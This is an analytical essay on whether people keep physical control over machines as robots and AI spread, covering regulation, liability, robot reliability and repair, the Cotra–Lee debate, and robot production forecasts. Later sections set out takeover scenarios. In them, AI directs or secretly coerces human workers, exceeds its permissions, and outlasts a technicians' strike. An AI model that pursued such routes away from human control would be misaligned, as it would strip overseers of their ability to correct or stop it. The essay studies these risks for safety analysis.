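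For industrial equipment, those advance rules will come largely from the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers will need an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Autonomous mobile machines must let a human supervisor stop them remotely or send them to a safe position. This comes close to legally requiring that people keep physical control, but it applies only to new machines, and a remote stop protects people only if someone is willing to use it.

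American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every federal standard that applied to it and began paid rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). One of the standards requires a foot control for the brakes, which the car doesn't have.

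Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took the slower route of applying for an exemption and got one for 2,500 vehicles a year, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Tesla didn't apply for an exemption, and it has asked NHTSA to keep its answers to the audit confidential. NHTSA hasn't said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Meanwhile, Tesla opened a service in Dallas in November and plans to open another in Miami on 10 December.

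NHTSA is rewriting the standards that cause this difficulty. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, and it plans to change the rules on mirrors. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on tests of how well the software drives, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that the agency's head had recently said final rules for cars without manual controls would come soon. Until then the existing standards apply. If the agency keeps to these plans, it may drop the old hardware rules well before the driving tests are ready.

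States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate, so companies face different rules in each. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national standards and override many state rules. It advanced in a House committee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Its sponsor's bills of 2017 and 2021 never became law, as FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) notes. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that includes a framework for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Trucks carrying hazardous cargo would still need a person on board.

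Older safety rules weren't written with walking robots in mind. Cutting the power to an ordinary industrial arm usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. The International Organization for Standardization revised its main standard for industrial robots in 2025, and has separately been drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that have to balance actively. Without an agreed standard, a factory owner has trouble showing that a humanoid can safely work beside staff, so it is easier to keep staff out of the robot's area.

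### What courts and insurers have done

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of it, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

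The award was large for a car crash but only about a quarter of one percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue. It came more than six years after the accident. Software changes completely in that time, so a court may punish a company for a system it no longer sells. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin while the case was still waiting for trial.

The jury placed the other two thirds of the blame on the driver. That gives a manufacturer a reason to keep a human nominally in charge, because that person can then share liability for a crash. The passenger in a driverless taxi can't be held responsible for the driving. Liability could therefore slow the step to full autonomy while encouraging supervision in which people take the blame without having much control.

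Lawmakers can shift this burden through the details of a statute. A bill in Ohio would require companies that run driverless ride services to carry $1 million of insurance. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* quotes a lawyer who supports the bill but thinks it would force injured people to prove a design flaw. He wants owners or manufacturers to be automatically responsible.

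Some insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in some policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance against AI that performs badly.

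A company whose insurance excludes AI can still use it, but has to pay for accidents itself. A rich, cautious company may therefore slow down, while a start-up with few assets may carry on without cover, since it would go bankrupt after a serious accident anyway. Exclusions become a real barrier mainly where the law requires insurance, as the Ohio bill would.

### How far the protection reaches

Liability deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026. Suppose a company with that much in assets takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $126 million. Liability is therefore weakest for very large accidents, which matter most to the question of control. An AI system acting on its own has no assets, though its developer may still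 have to pay.

Courts also compensate people for injuries and losses they can prove. People can't easily sue over society depending too heavily on AI, or over a factory becoming harder to shut down, so a handover in which every machine worked well would produce very few lawsuits.

Regulation and liability do little to restrain a hacker, or an AI that exceeds its permissions, until someone notices. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes or only for scientific research, and the Machinery Regulation excludes machines built specially for the military or for temporary laboratory use. Companies could therefore develop very capable robots for military or research use before they had to meet the commercial rules.

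The largest gap in regulation may be factories with no staff. Much of the law on cars and robots exists to protect people nearby, such as passengers, pedestrians and workers. If a company fences off a site and removes the workers, the machines can injure far fewer people, and the difficult question of whether humanoids may work beside humans no longer arises. The site would still need environmental and building permits. But an automated factory that builds robots might face fewer safety obstacles than a driverless taxi in San Francisco, even though the factory matters more to who controls production.

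Governments can also relax rules when delay becomes harmful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due from August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In 2020 medical regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, although vaccines had usually taken much longer. Regulators still required large trials, but the process was faster because companies manufactured doses before they had results and officials reviewed data as it arrived. An approval that normally takes years may take months if a government wants it badly enough, and governments may want it more when rival countries are loosening their own rules.

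Defenders of regulation can reply that rules have held for a long time in aviation and medicine. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, yet large passenger jets still fly with at least two pilots. European regulators studied letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, and concluded in 2025 that they could not show it to be as safe as having two. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the United States grounded the model for 20 months, at great cost to a politically powerful manufacturer. Since 1962, the FDA has required evidence that new drugs work, despite decades of complaints about the delay.

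These cases show that a rich country can keep humans in charge of capable machines for two generations, but several things made regulation easier. Crashes and drug injuries are public, the victims are identifiable, and passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe. A second pilot adds only a little to the price of a ticket, so airlines lose little by obeying the rule. Driverless taxis and hospital robots share most of these features, so regulators may well hold them back for years. Regulation may delay robot factories less, because they have no passengers who might stay away and their owners might lose far more by waiting.

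## How much human upkeep do robots and AI systems need?

A factory without staff still breaks down. If only people can repair it, they have some control over it whatever the law says, because the machines stop soon after the repairs do. How much control they have depends on how often robots fail, how long repairs take, and whether other robots can do them.

### The arithmetic of repair

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of hours a machine runs before it breaks. Availability is the share of the time that it is fit to work:

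Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

A hypothetical fleet of one million robots, each running 100 hours a week, would run 100 million hours a week in total. If each robot failed once per 500 hours and each repair took a technician four hours, the fleet would have 200,000 failures a week and need 800,000 hours of repair work. That would occupy 20,000 technicians working 40 hours a week.

| MTBF (hours) | Availability | Failures per week | Full-time technicians |
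| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 92.6% | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Availability figures don't show most of the difference in upkeep. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 93% availability for a robot that someone has to repair twice a week. The table also assumes that a technician starts each repair immediately. A robot that fails every 50 hours and then loses 100 working hours waiting for a part is available only a third of the time.

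If they worked at human speed, the million robots would do as much work as 2.5 million people on 40-hour weeks. Hiring even 200,000 technicians would offset only 8% of the jobs the robots replaced. Many owners would accept that, so robots could spread widely while still depending on a large human workforce.

If robots could repair robots but took eight hours instead of four, repairs would occupy 1.6% of the fleet's time at an MTBF of 500 hours and 16% at 50 hours. This share is the repair time divided by the MTBF. A fleet can therefore keep up with its own breakdowns as long as the average repair takes less time than the MTBF, a condition that even fairly poor robots could meet.

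Getting robots to do every kind of repair is much harder. If robots did 95% of the repair work, the fleet with a 500-hour MTBF would still need 1,000 human technicians. A fleet 20 times larger would need 20,000, as many as the original fleet needs without robot repairs. Someone also has to make the spare parts, which takes factories, mines and power stations that need repairs too.

### What tests and deployments have found

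Robots also need people when nothing has broken, because they drop things, jam and get stuck. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available AI models on the same robot arm, which had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best models took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the arm by remote control. An operator, who didn't know which model was running, had to stop the arm for safety in about 4% of runs with the two fastest models and 19% with the slowest.

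PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides from the same project, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists. If each assist took 30 seconds, a million robots running 100 hours a week would need more than 300,000 full-time helpers, which is more people than it would take to repair robots that break every 50 hours. But a company preparing a robot for one job would probably need fewer assists, because Arkhangelskiy deliberately used each model's default training recipe and only about 13 hours of demonstrations.

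Amazon has done better with a robotic system that packs items into crowded fabric shelves in one of its warehouses, described in *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. Human observers checked 100,000 attempts and found that 86% succeeded, 9% failed harmlessly, and 5% ended with an item dropped, damaged or badly placed. At that pace, each robot makes a mistake that somebody should fix about every five minutes. One person also inspects incoming items and feeds them to three robots. Hudson and colleagues work for Amazon, but they published the failures in detail, which is unusual.

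There is less evidence on humanoid robots, and most of it comes from companies that sell them. Figure AI tested its Figure 02 model for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded sheet metal for welding. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. The company had aimed for 84-second cycles, over 99% accuracy and no human interventions, but it gives no results for these targets. At three parts per cycle, its totals imply an average of about 150 seconds per cycle, though the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line.

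Figure AI says that there were few hardware failures and that the forearm failed most often. Even 1,250 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the mean time between failures was above about 420 hours.

BMW has since tried using a Figure robot to move components into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, the plant's logistics chief, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

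Chinese factories report similar gaps. At the bearing maker ZhaoFeng, a humanoid robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. About a dozen robots there logged around 1,000 hours in a year and handled 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%. At 35 to 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts would take only about 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours seem to be the robots' combined total. If so, each robot averaged less than two hours a week.

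UBTech admits that its Walker S2 robot is only 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and hopes to reach 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). The robot can change its own battery, but a person has to change its hands between tasks.

Some companies claim much more impressive results. Xiaomi says that its humanoid's success rate at feeding nuts to a car assembly line rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, against about 99% for people. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, but Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that 98% still means about eight failures per eight-hour shift, twice the human number. The maker of another robot, the G2, says that the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots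 face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A G2 has also taken as little as 12.9 seconds to do a job that took a worker 18 seconds. These are single, narrow tasks, and neither company has said how much servicing its robots needed.

Short battery life need not add much human work. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while factory shifts last eight to 12. Figure AI claims five hours for its newer model, Figure 03. A fleet whose robots work for three hours and then charge for one needs a third more robots to do the same work, but no extra people if the robots can plug themselves in. In May 2026 Figure AI livestreamed its robots taking turns sorting packages for about 200 hours, according to NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026). They handled 249,560 packages, or about one every three seconds.

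Better statistics may follow. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT proposed counting the hours that robots work autonomously, adjusted for how much they produce, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. This measure would reveal slow or idle robots, but not how many people keep them running.

### Hands and the sense of touch

A technician making repairs has to reach into cramped joints, find connectors and tighten screws without stripping them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots won't learn this kind of skill from their usual training, which relies heavily on videos of people at work. Videos don't record touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

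Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When Johansson's team anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

Brooks thinks more data alone won't solve this. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit them, and so knew what to preserve. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems learn which movement to make based on what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas a person often follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company sells warehouse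 robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

The match demonstration can also support the view that robots could do repairs without a good sense of touch, because the woman did light the match. If robots took four times as long as a human technician for each repair, the hypothetical fleet with a 500-hour MTBF would still spend only about 3% of its time on repairs. However, the woman had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, and she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand.

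Arkhangelskiy's test gives a reason to think that software causes much of robots' current slowness. The arm had only a two-fingered gripper, yet it moved items seven times faster when a person controlled it than when software did.

Engineers can also design around a missing skill. A person stowing items in an Amazon warehouse holds back an elastic band and shifts the shelf's contents with one hand while inserting the new item with the other. Hudson and colleagues used a separate machine to hold back the band and built a gripper with a sliding metal plank to make space and small conveyor belts to push the item in. People are faster at the work inside the shelf, but the overall rates are close. The gripper still relies on sensing force, as Brooks would expect, and it has trouble with soft items that don't transmit force consistently.

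Robots could also be easier to repair. McKinsey recommends joints or whole limbs that a technician can swap quickly. A robot that can unlatch a broken arm and attach another doesn't need to mend a wire inside the elbow, and the broken arm can go to a workshop with specialised machines. This works for equipment designed with robots in mind, but a 30-year-old power station has few parts that unlatch.

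Unfamiliar jobs may be harder for robots than delicate ones. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson listed 15 household tasks as a challenge for humanoids, and the start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the start-up's robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. Learning to turn a sock inside out took about eight hours of demonstrations. Holson then published a harder list, which included hammering a nail and making a bed. More than seven months later, nobody had announced a solution to any task on it. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work, but a serious repair can take hours and may involve a fault that nobody has shown the robot how to fix.

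### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In their Asterisk conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without human upkeep altogether. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she says it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

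To meet Cotra's demanding standard, the AI systems would have to keep their power stations, buildings and chips working if every human died. They would also have to expand by mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and making more chips. In time they would need new sources of energy and materials, and new science to exploit them.

Lee's scepticism comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years earlier, he watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch at George Mason University. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects the work of making them reliable, the cost of maintenance staff and thin profit margins. For humanoids, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to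 a fleet of 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra believes that poor software holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once, and factories would already be making more. The results from Amazon and Arkhangelskiy fit her view, at least for simple handling jobs.

Lee's main worry about robot bodies is how long they last. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He compares the problem with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that AI systems might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks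 it could take decades.

Durability may improve faster than Lee's analogy suggests, because engineers can wear out many parts faster in tests than in normal use. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. A wire that bends every two seconds would reach that number after about 11,000 hours, or about two years at 100 hours a week. A test rig that bends it ten times a second would reach it in just over three weeks. But a rig tests one kind of wear at a time, and dust, heat and grease can cause failures that its designers didn't anticipate.

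They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings prevent which faults on particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could recover much of it by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes.

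Lee questions how large the profit would be. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and that people remain mainly to deal with faults. Cotra says the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained staff holds back new factories in the United States. If that shortage is as serious as she suggests, chipmakers have a strong reason to record what their experts know. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts disappear without warning, but a real AI system would probably work beside them for years first.

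Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. A machine bolted to the factory floor is usually cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, as long as somebody brings it parts and repairs it. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) describes a Beijing cleaning service that sends a human cleaner along with its robot.

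The last 1% takes more people than it seems, because the work is spread out. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or pull fibre through a crawl space. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together.

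Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if neither specialised nor general robots took over more of the work of producing AI. Lee would make his earlier if humanoids quickly became cheaper and easier to repair, or if their numbers grew rapidly. Even robots with poor hands would count, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still few humanoids, that would reassure him that people were still essential.

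By late 2026 robotics had clearly not stagnated, and humanoid production was growing fast. But more than 60% of the robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Hindustan Times, so a rising count is not enough for Lee's test. Data on how often robots fail when they work full weeks for years would bear most directly on his case, but manufacturers have published almost none.

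### When AI directs people

Lee and Cotra agree that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before it became self-sufficient, because this doesn't require human-like hands or durable robots. The AI would still need willing or coerced workers.

Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a sizeable AI population with only thousands of people doing the work the robots can't, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Lee adds that if a civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that break down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

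This arrangement could also bring full automation closer. The start-up Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to cover an employee's whole salary if it finds the job interesting enough. An AI that directed workers through cameras would collect similar recordings. These would capture some of the tacit knowledge that Lee worries about, and recordings of repairs could help train robots to do later ones.

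An AI could start building such a workforce without seizing anything, by hiring people for ordinary jobs. A technician who receives a sensible instruction and a normal wage has little reason to ask who originally issued it. AI systems might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure the systems need, perhaps in secret, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence.

### Why control could go before the last worker

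Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole production chain, count the people and machines at each step, and track how those counts change. As long as millions of people are needed, an AI acting against humanity would need cooperation from a large part of the economy. Once only thousands or hundreds are needed, a few defectors or prisoners might be enough, since finding a thousand willing helpers would take only about one person in eight million.

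The number of people an AI needs for upkeep is only a rough guide to their power over it, because they have to be able to withhold their labour together. Tens of millions of people in different countries and industries would find that hard, especially if they relied on the same machines for food and electricity. Their power also depends on how hard they are to replace. If only 20,000 technicians know how to repair a fleet, they have a strong position. If an AI can talk any able-bodied person through the job over an earpiece, it can replace strikers with anyone willing to do the work, so each worker has less power over it even though it still needs just as many.

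A technicians' strike would have even less effect if the robots were more reliable. Suppose all the technicians looking after the hypothetical fleet walked out and failures occurred at random. With an MTBF of 50 hours, only about 14% of the robots would still be running after a week. With an MTBF of 500 hours, 82% would be running after a week and 45% after four weeks. At 5,000 hours, about 59% would still be running after six months. The AI could use that time to find replacement technicians, and a stock of spare robots would give it more time.

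Planned Obsolescence uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines in an industry could just barely keep producing without people. Cotra doubts that anyone would recognise this point at the time, because no company would remove all its staff to test whether the machines could manage. She expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the production chain and it is unclear how hard they would be to replace.

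AI's need for human upkeep protects people more from extinction than from losing control. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed repairs would destroy itself too, but it could stay in charge while keeping its technicians alive, paying them and telling them what to fix.

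## How fast can robots, factories and power supplies be built today?

AI would need a very large number of robots before it could do without human workers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly the world's factories and parts suppliers could build them if robots suddenly learned to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they don't model robots that help to build robots or a superintelligent AI in charge. Their numbers are therefore a baseline for a rushed expansion run by people.

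### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière put little weight on the projection that factories would make about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031 if output kept doubling every six months. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because companies buy those for inspection and security work.

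Most robots that do useful factory work are arms and other fixed machines, and their numbers are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, raising the number in use by 9%, to five million. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 in 2029.

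Humanoid production has kept growing fast in 2026, though nobody knows the exact number. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000. It expects over 50,000 for the year, and Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000. Either forecast, compared with Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 for 2025, means output is still doubling every six or seven months.

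The two firms disagree much more about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments, or over 13,000 robots in six months, in "industrial and commercial" uses. Counterpoint puts 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots. Adding the 19% that greet or guide people in places such as shops brings Counterpoint's total to only 37%. In its count, most humanoids still go to entertainment, data collection or research. Smart Analytics Global probably counts some of the entertainment robots as commercial, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer.

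What robots are used for matters for any forecast, because the market for dancing robots is limited, while a robot that did a job more cheaply than a worker would find buyers almost everywhere. It also matters for physical control, because a robot reduces AI's need for human labour only if it makes, moves or repairs things.

Other evidence favours Counterpoint's lower figure. Only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, according to *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) by Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis. The robotics federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold that year for industrial and professional use, and its secretary general said many of them were not doing productive work. Carmakers typically had fewer than a hundred per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales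 worldwide*. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth in shipments came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do the work, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects clearer growth in industry in the first half of 2027.

### What happened in past emergencies

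Denain and Rivière estimated how much a sudden need speeds up production by comparing how fast the output of various goods grew before and after the need arose. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War changed demand and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, a ratio of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the ratio was about 1.4. American and European production of artillery shells was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year.

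Denain and Rivière multiply the current growth of robot production by 1.4 to 2.2, a range they take from the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped output already grows about 2.3-fold a year. They estimate that after a shock it could double every five to eight months, and that output of arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months.

This range omits the most extreme cases. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, although the industry still took four years to build up from nearly nothing. At the low end, the growth rate for small attack drones rose only about 1.2-fold after the war in Ukraine began. That figure is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's own account of drone makers who started in small workshops and reached an output of more than two million drones a year.

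It isn't clear whether wartime production is a good guide to how fast robots could be built. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, but few would order them to make humanoid robots in peacetime. However, a robot that could replace a manual worker might attract more money than any of these goods did.

### Factories and the parts that go into them

Output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open, however much money is invested. The construction lag, the time between committing materials to a new plant and the plant producing anything, is six to nine months at best in China and more often 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. An American company can save time by converting a car plant. Ford took eight to ten months to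 switch a Louisville factory to electric vehicles.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this partly on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will make 6,000. It now makes between 150 and 500, so the estimate depends on output rising at least twelvefold, but car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot as RoboFab would make robots at that rate.

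Denain and Rivière think that 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. RoboFab's staffing plan implies nearly 800,000 workers, but Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people per robot. Even the highest figure is small compared with the number of people who make cars, so a shortage of workers probably wouldn't delay production for long.

Some robot parts are much scarcer than labour, though cameras are plentiful. Suppliers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, which are sets of gears between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, for example, it turns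 3,000 revolutions a minute into 60 and multiplies the torque almost 50 times. The gears have to be accurate to within micrometres.

A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers of several kinds. The number of humanoids that a part can support is its yearly production divided by the number in each robot:

- Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year, which go into joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips. Each humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots.
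- They make about two million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Each humanoid needs four, which again gives 500,000.
- They make about 12 million strain wave gears, compact reducers for wrists and fingers. These would be enough for a million humanoids.

The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025, but it assumes that humanoid makers get the whole supply of reducers. With only a fifth of it, they could build 100,000 robots a year, about twice what Counterpoint expects for 2026. Better hands would also lower the limit by requiring more reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

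However, suppliers can expand reducer production. It doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and they think a shock could make it grow 10- to 30-fold. Other parts would then become scarce. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

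### How many robots by the end of 2030?

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027 and companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time, but think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime comparisons alone had suggested 10 to 30 million, but they lowered their estimate after analyzing factories and parts. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million.

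Market analysts expect far fewer humanoids. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 in 2030, and the research firm IDC forecasts 510,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and Bank of America expects 1.2 million worldwide. These forecasts are compatible with Denain and Rivière's work, because the analysts forecast sales of robots that improve gradually, while Denain and Rivière ask what factories could deliver if robots became useful overnight. All four forecasts are lower than what Denain and Rivière think industry could clearly make, so the analysts seem to expect weak demand to limit the number of robots more than factory capacity does.

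Even if factories built ten million humanoids a year and each ran 100 hours a week, like the hypothetical repair fleet, a year's production would do the work of only about 25 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so people would still do nearly all of it for years after robots could do it, much as Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee expect.

The same production figures are less reassuring about AI taking control. If Cotra is right that AI systems could get by with millions of robots and only thousands of human helpers, industry could build enough robots within about three years of a jump in demand, even with people running every factory. The figures don't show whether she or Lee is right about the number of helpers.

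### Could car factories build a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher estimate based on the weight of cars made each year. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if half of that capacity could go into robots, the car industry could make around 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

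Todd argues that buyers would want that many because the robots would be cheap. He assumes that manufacturing costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. If it worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost 40 cents an hour. His argument applies only if robots can replace human workers, and he expects less demand if they work badly.

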